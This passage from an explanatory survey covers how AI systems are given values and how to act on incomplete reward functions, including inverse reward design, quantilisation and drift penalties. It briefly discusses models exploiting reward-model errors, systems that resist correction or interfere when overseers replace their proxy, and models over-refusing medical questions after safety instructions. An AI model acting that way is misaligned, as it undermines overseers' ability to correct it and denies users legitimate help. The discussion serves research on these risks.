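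Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested rubrics as a training signal in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released that year, their best method improved results by up to about 30% compared with training on a language model's overall ratings. HealthBench also grades responses with rubrics, which physicians wrote, so the result shows that training on rubrics improves performance on other rubrics, but not whether patients would be better off.

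### Written constitutions

Some developers state values in a document that covers all conversations. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares pairs of answers using a list of principles, and its judgements replace many of the human comparisons in training. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave.

Both companies have sought public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They then trained a model on the rules that had broad support. This model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and showed less bias on a standard test. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries and revised parts of the Model Spec that differed from respondents' views.

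But proposals that win broad support can be very vague. Klingefjord and colleagues found statements in the Anthropic project such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". People with opposite views could vote for either. In the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord (2024) made a similar complaint about Claude's constitution at the time, which included a principle about supporting "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". People understand freedom differently, and the principle includes no conditions for when it applies.

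In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop this into a general argument against free text. Suppose a chatbot has been told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing might help them learn, and explaining the concepts would do some of both. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or integrity, so the chatbot has to infer this from its training data every time.

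This also makes mistakes hard to fix. When a model gives a harmful answer, developers can't easily tell whether it misunderstood "helpful", "safe" or how they relate. If they add an instruction to be safe, the model might start refusing all medical questions. Edelman and colleagues also worry about slogans. Someone who proposes "Abolish the Police" may be signalling loyalty to a group or expressing a considered view about public safety, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which.

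The charge is convincing for short lists of principles, but weaker for documents that explain their principles. OpenAI's Model Spec states whose instructions take priority and includes worked examples. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list with a much longer constitution that gives the reasons for what it asks of Claude. Edelman and colleagues would probably reply that a model still has to interpret all this text, and they do count the Model Spec as free text. But values cards are text too, and in the example conversation Klingefjord and colleagues published, GPT-4 had to choose which cards applied and decide what they meant. Researchers could settle part of the dispute by giving one model the same values as principles, as explained principles and as cards, then comparing how consistently it handles new cases with each.

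### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value" as an alternative to both free text and bare preferences. Such a model limits what counts as a value or a norm without specifying which ones people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they say.

They describe four kinds of limit, which designers can combine:

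- A value must have a certain form. Moral graph elicitation, for example, excludes criteria that are only means to an end, such as acquiring wealth.
- A norm must connect to what people do. A rule counts because a community accepts it or because it came from a legitimate process.
- A value must pass some basic test, such as remaining useful across many situations or being justifiable to everyone it affects.
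- A new value must improve on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission. Respect for the other person might explain when honesty should come before tact.

An assistant with such a model might ask someone who wants to live healthily whether she cares about energy and enjoyment or about living as long as possible. A system that treated every stated wish alike might instead start optimising her blood test results. Edelman and colleagues also cite work on agents that learn norms quickly by looking for group behaviour that individual desires don't explain, and on systems that consider which rules everyone could agree to.

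The limits are themselves value judgements. Edelman and colleagues treat a response like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" as a preference with deeper values behind it. The religious woman in the interview might answer that obeying God is her deepest value. A filter that removes slogans could therefore also remove some protected values, which people hold as absolute rules.

Edelman and colleagues say their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Their most developed example is the moral graph, which three of them created. They also hope to use thick models in markets and government. For example, an organisation might negotiate on behalf of thousands of customers and pay an AI company according to how much the customers' lives improve. They acknowledge that how to measure this improvement without inviting manipulation is still unsolved.

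### Leaving hard cases to people

Chang also wants AI systems to work with values directly. She argues that a measurable proxy for a value always fails in some circumstances. Amazon, for instance, built a recruiting system that looked for people who resembled its past hires. Most of those hires were men, and the system marked down CVs that mentioned being captain of a women's chess club. A health care algorithm used people's medical costs to predict who would need the most care. Black patients had often received less care for the same illness, so the algorithm missed more than half of the Black patients it should have selected.

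Chang therefore proposes training systems on considered value judgements, with a separate algorithm for each group of choices in which the same things matter. This would avoid some crude proxies, but a recorded judgement is still only evidence of a value, and the people who make it can be biased or mistaken.

The more distinctive part of her design is how it handles options that are on a par. A hiring system would rank candidates as better, worse, equal or on a par, and refer the last group to people. Suppose it refers productive Arun and team-minded Bing, the candidates from the earlier example. The hiring committee can commit to productivity as something the firm stands for, or it can choose Arun without making that commitment, which Chang calls drifting.

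After a commitment, the system makes the smallest change that puts Arun ahead and keeps its existing rankings. The earlier scores can illustrate this, although Chang's account of parity doesn't depend on them. With those scores, Arun ranks first only if productivity has more than half of the weight, so the commitment raises the lower limit of the committee's range from 40% to just above 50%. Suppose Charlie and Delicia then apply. Charlie scores 7 for productivity and 5 for teamwork, and Delicia scores 5 and 7. Before the commitment, they would have been another hard case, but now Charlie ranks first. If the committee had drifted instead, the system would have recorded its choice of Arun but continued to treat similar cases as hard.

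Chang insists that people must make the commitment themselves. In her view, committing to an option can give it value it didn't have before, so even a perfect prediction of what the committee would do can't replace the committee's own commitment. Her view conflicts with recent systems that let a language model answer for the person.

Her proposal is a sketch of a design, supported by philosophical argument and examples like this one. It suits decisions that a committee already makes, but a chatbot with millions of users couldn't refer every hard case to people. Commitments could also hide favouritism. A committee might commit to productivity because some members are fond of Arun, and Delicia would then lose because of a rule made to benefit him.

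After a system is in use, people can also help decide what matters. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people who used language models as research assistants to keep a diary of responses that didn't fit the situation. The participants noted what they had been trying to do, what went wrong and how they reacted. In workshops of about three hours, they then discussed which values had been at risk and designed ways to respond.

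The study's participants mostly described unexpected responses, failed tasks and social missteps, and rarely abstract ethical violations. The values at risk included research integrity and sustainability. Some participants imagined maps or sliders for adjusting a model's behaviour, while others thought the right response was sometimes not to use the model. A system that learned only from ratings would miss that choice, because people who stop using it leave no ratings. The researchers recruited participants through their own academic networks and aimed to explore possible designs, so the study doesn't show whether such controls would work.

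### How the methods compare

| Method | What people are asked for | What is stored | How conflicts are settled | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph | Accounts of their choices, and judgements of which value is wiser | Values cards, linked by context | PageRank, with some conflicts left open | Trial with 500 Americans, but no trained model by April 2024 |
| Armstrong's synthesis | Partial preferences, and preferences about them | One utility function | Adjustable weights | Research plan |
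| Context-aware reward model | Comparisons with a stated context | A network that scores answers in context | A separate score for each context, or an average across contexts | Large gains on generated data, small ones on real votes |
| Rubrics | Criteria and points | A checklist, often for one question | Adding up points | Gains on medical questions that also use rubrics |
| Constitution with public input | Proposed rules and votes | A list of principles | Broad support, then the model's interpretation | One trained model with less bias and similar ability |
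| Thick models of value | Values or norms in a set form, often with reasons | Values or norms and how they relate | Reasons why one improves on another | Mostly theoretical |
| Chang's design | Value judgements, and commitments in hard cases | Rankings that include parity | People decide hard cases | Design sketch |
| Diaries and workshops | Examples of responses that didn't fit | Descriptions and proposed controls | Discussion | 12 participants |

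The moral graph trial included the only direct comparison between two of these methods, which measured how participants felt about the process. A more demanding test would be to train copies of one model using different methods, then ask the people who supplied the values to judge the copies' answers without knowing which method produced them.

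## Acting on a value function known to be incomplete

The makers of the route planner may suspect that their formula leaves something out without knowing that the missing factor is lighting. They can still limit the damage by changing how the planner uses the formula. Every way of doing this gives up some benefit, and none protects against all kinds of error.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

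A designer usually checks a reward function only against the situations she has in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the function as evidence of what she wants in those situations, not as a definition of what she wants everywhere. In the paper's example, a designer expects her robot to meet only dirt and grass, so she rewards it for reaching its target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward function does not account for.

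The robot considers many candidates for the true reward. For each candidate w, it calculates

P(w, given the stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × V(w)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's probability before the robot sees the stated reward. V(w) is the value, under w, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so a candidate is not more probable just because it assigns high value to all behaviour.

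Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each dirt cell it crosses. On the training map, it can cross 2 dirt cells and 2 grass cells, or go around over 6 dirt cells. The designer could have written a reward that sends it across the grass or one that sends it around, and she chose the second. If the true penalty for grass is 1 point per cell, crossing is worth −4 and going around −6, so with β at 1 she would have chosen that reward only 12% of the time. If the penalty is 5 points, crossing is worth −12, and she would have chosen it 99.8% of the time. A robot that initially considered the two penalties equally likely is now 89% sure that the penalty is 5.

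The training map has no lava, so V and Z are the same whatever lava is worth, and her choice doesn't change the robot's probabilities for lava. Suppose the robot can take a short route over 6 dirt cells and 2 lava cells, or a detour over 12 dirt cells. It considers three values for lava equally likely.

| Value of a lava cell | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −46 | −12 |
| 0 | −6 | −12 |
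| +20 | +34 | −12 |
| Average | −6 | −12 |
| Worst case | −46 | −12 |

A robot that plans for the average case drives through the lava, just as it would if it were certain that lava carried no penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route whose worst possible outcome is best, so it takes the detour. This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar terrain that would turn out to be valuable. If the terrain had been gold, worth 20 points per cell, the detour would have earned it 46 fewer points than driving through.

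Which route has the better worst case also depends on the baseline for scoring. If the robot scores both routes relative to the short one, the short route scores 0 whatever lava is worth, and the detour scores +34, −6 or −46. The short route now has the better worst case. In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by scoring relative to the robot's average behaviour on the training map.

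In the main experiments, 5% of the cells on the test maps were lava, and the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally. It also avoided lava when lava had no label and the robot received only 50 numbers describing each cell. In another version, two sensors agreed on every cell during training, but in testing lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

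The route planner could use this method if its map data recorded lighting, even if its formula ignored lighting. Worst-case planning wouldn't help if the data didn't record lighting or if no candidate reward used it. A planner whose data included dozens of unfamiliar features might also find a terrible worst case on every route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using this uncertainty well would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops that idea, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines it with cautious planning.

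### Leaving things alone and checking often

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that pursuing a fixed, incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. They also analyse ways to prevent this, one of which is to keep every attribute that the proxy omits unchanged. If the proxy correctly measures the value of the other attributes, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true value.

This can be very restrictive. In the recommender example, which starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and keeping diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of that. With the remaining 2, the system can't do better than 1 each for revenue and engagement quality, so true value stays at 16 although 20 is possible.

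Something nobody has listed is also hard to keep constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to penalise any large difference from the world as it would have been without the AI system. This penalty can cover unlisted attributes, but it also discourages large improvements.

A person could also check the machine at regular intervals and replace its proxy or switch it off. Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing, because the machine could greatly reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its proxy before the first check. The only safe policy would then be never to run it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume the machine is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy.

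They then prove that true value improves near the current state if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that gain the most value from an extra unit of resource. In the recommender example, these are the scarcest attributes. A proxy for revenue and engagement quality is therefore right at (1, 1, 7, 7), even though it does harm in the long run. It stops helping at (5, 5, 5, 5), so a person should replace it there.

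The guarantee therefore holds only if change is slow enough that, between one human correction and the next, the machine cannot leave the region where its proxy works. The person must also know which attributes currently matter most, and the machine must not interfere when she replaces the proxy.

Progress can stall even with good supervision. Suppose the proxy can contain only two attributes and the system is at (3, 3, 3, 8.54), where true value is 17.5. Three attributes are equally scarce, so a proxy that includes two of them might lead the machine to sacrifice the third. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this by combining the two remedies. At each check, the person puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the machine trades one for the other while keeping the rest constant.

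| Step | State | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3, 3, 8.54) | 17.5 |
| 1 | (6.40, 3, 3, 6.40) | 18.8 |
| 2 | (5, 5, 3, 6.40) | 19.4 |
| 3 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

They prove that this process converges to the best possible state if, among other conditions, returns never increase and each extra unit of an attribute takes at least as many resources as the last. This is the best guarantee in their paper, but it also requires the most from people, who must know how to value the two attributes in the proxy and be able to hold all the others constant.

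### Staying close to a starting model

Chatbot developers can't list everything their reward model omits, but they have a starting model whose answers are mostly acceptable. The drift penalty in RLHF keeps the trained model close to that starting model, which makes unusual answers harder to learn, whether they are good or bad. If the starting model gives an answer a thousandth as often as its usual one, the rare answer needs a reward advantage of β × ln 1,000, or about 6.9β, to become equally likely after training, where β is the weight of the penalty.

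A closeness penalty can fail completely if the reward has heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x⁴, which is the power law from the earlier example of selection. A model can answer normally most of the time and occasionally give an answer with an enormous error in its favour:

| Error at least | Starting probability | Probability after training | Average reward gained | KL divergence |
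|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10⁸ | 10% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 1% | 100 | 0.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10²⁴ | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.05 |

The reward grows while the penalty shrinks, so no fixed β prevents this. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the new answers are no better than the old ones.

Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They also examined existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, so the failure may not be common in practice. Training would also have to find these extremely rare answers, and the proof doesn't show that it would. Developers can close this loophole by capping the reward.

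### Choosing from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation, a limit that applies to each action separately. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes her example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser instead starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people usually take. It ranks them by the value function and picks at random from the top fraction q.

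*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the cut-off as the lowest score that an ordinary action exceeds with probability at most q. Actions above the cut-off become 1/q times as likely as before, and actions below it are never chosen. Actions exactly at the cut-off share any remaining probability.

Suppose cyclists in a city ride 10,000 routes equally often. Two are unlit towpaths, which the planner's formula scores highest. The time savings on the other routes are spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes, and the formula ranks those routes correctly.

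| How the planner chooses | Average time saved | Chance of an unlit towpath |
|---|---|---|
| Like an ordinary cyclist | 10 minutes | 0.02% |
| From the top 10% | 19 minutes | 0.2% |
| From the top 1% | 19.9 minutes | 2% |
| The highest score | at least 20 minutes | 100% |

Choosing from the top 10% gives the cyclist nearly all of the time savings with little of the risk. The planner can do this without data on which routes are dangerous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten.

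More generally, if ordinary actions cause an average harm of c, a quantiliser causes an average harm of at most c/q. *When to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof that, among rules that make no action more than 1/q times likelier, none achieves a higher expected score. This limit also prevents the heavy-tailed failure above, because with q at 1%, an answer with a starting probability of 1 in 10²⁴ could become at most 100 times likelier.

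A quantiliser gives up much of the available benefit when most of it comes from rare actions. If one route in 10,000 saved an hour, a planner choosing at random from the top 1% would pick it only 1% of the time. A quantiliser also never takes an action that has no chance of occurring under ordinary behaviour, however good.

The guarantee depends on how safe ordinary behaviour is. If one ordinary action in 200 causes a disaster, choosing from the top 1% can raise the chance of disaster to 50%. The risk compounds with repeated choices. Choosing from the top 10% ten separate times can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times likelier than under ordinary behaviour. A system can avoid this compounding by choosing among whole plans, but its designers then need a distribution of ordinary plans.

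Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because it can make an answer at most n times as likely as before. But this limit doesn't guarantee that more selection is better. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the fitted curve for best-of-n sampling eventually turned downwards.

### Stopping early

Developers can also stop training when fresh human judgements of the outputs stop improving. But the same stopping point applies to many kinds of prompt, so training may go too far on some and not far enough on others.

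Jacek Karwowski and colleagues derived a more formal rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They treat the proxy and the true reward as directions in space, and assume that designers know the largest possible angle between them. Training stops when further optimisation of the proxy could lower the true reward, given any true reward within that angle. This avoids overoptimisation, but gives up useful progress whenever the proxy is better than the worst case. Designers would also have to justify the angle they assume.

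Waiting for signs of trouble assumes that people will still be able to stop the system. Maier and colleagues call for a limit, arguing that strong optimisation favours systems that resist correction, so people might notice the turning point too late. This is a good reason for caution with systems that act on their own for long periods, but it applies less strongly to a model that developers can test and discard between training runs.

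### Avoiding a large loss on any one value

A system can also keep several values separate and give extra weight to losses. The strictest rule of this kind, maximin, ranks actions by their worst result on any value. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested softer rules. The most successful of their new rules, called SFELLA, transforms the result x on each value and adds up the transformed results:

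f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above zero

f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

A loss of 0.1 on one value counts as −0.105, and a gain of 0.11 on another offsets it. A loss of 3 counts as −19.1, and offsetting it takes a gain of about 194 million. The rule therefore lets modest gains elsewhere offset small losses but treats large losses almost like violations of a protected value. The result depends heavily on the units, however. Halving the unit for losses would turn the loss of 3 into a loss of 6, which counts as −402.

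Smith and colleagues tested the rules on simple grid worlds, where an agent had to finish a task quickly without causing side effects. They compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with an existing threshold rule, which first brings side effects to an acceptable level and then pursues the task. A separate measure, which the agents didn't see, scored the results after training:

| Task | Plain sum | SFELLA | Threshold rule |
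|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Deliver unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Reach a goal and close the doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Move a box without trapping it in a corner | −4.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 |

SFELLA usually failed on the last task because the penalty for moving the box was too small. When the researchers multiplied that penalty by 10, SFELLA scored 40. When they divided it by 10, all three rules scored −4. Even with a loss-averse formula, someone has to decide how much each side effect counts.

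SFELLA did better than the threshold rule during training on the other three tasks. On the breakable bottles task, it averaged 6.5, compared with 1.8 for the threshold rule. The threshold rule sometimes made the agent stop pursuing the task when the risk of side effects seemed too high, while SFELLA always gave the task some weight.

Too much loss aversion also wastes opportunities. In another experiment, agents had to balance food and drink and could also collect gold. One agent used an older rule called MORE, which caps the value of gains. Even when gold was most valuable, the MORE agent spent only about 40 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 258 for an agent using SFELLA. The SFELLA agent ended up with slightly less food and drink.

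When a system has many values, every action may harm at least one of them. If an action has a 10% chance of harming each of 30 values independently, the chance that it harms none is about 4%. Strict maximin would then usually favor doing nothing. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas call this decision paralysis in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. They suggest that the system ask a person for help when loss aversion rules out an action that a plain sum would have favored and no other usable plan remains. None of these rules protects a value that is missing from the list.

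### Recent training practice

Training reports from 2025 describe early stopping and penalties for drifting from a reference model, though developers don't use them everywhere. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a very weak drift penalty, with a weight of 0.001. During reasoning training, the company also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could drift a long way in stages.

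DeepSeek was more careful with rewards learned from preferences. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, it used them for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit errors in the reward. This limit is a form of early stopping, and the reason for it matches the theory.

Other developers have dropped the drift penalty for reasoning tasks. Researchers at ByteDance and collaborators did so in *DAPO* (2025), arguing that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek likewise said that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. Dropping the penalty makes sense when a program can check the final answer, because the reward then has fewer errors for the model to exploit. These results don't support dropping it when the reward is a prediction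 of what people will like.

Quantilisation seems to have had less direct influence. *Explained simply*, an introduction to the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as still theoretical. But DeepSeek used a related technique for R1, sampling many answers from a model, keeping the good ones and training on those.
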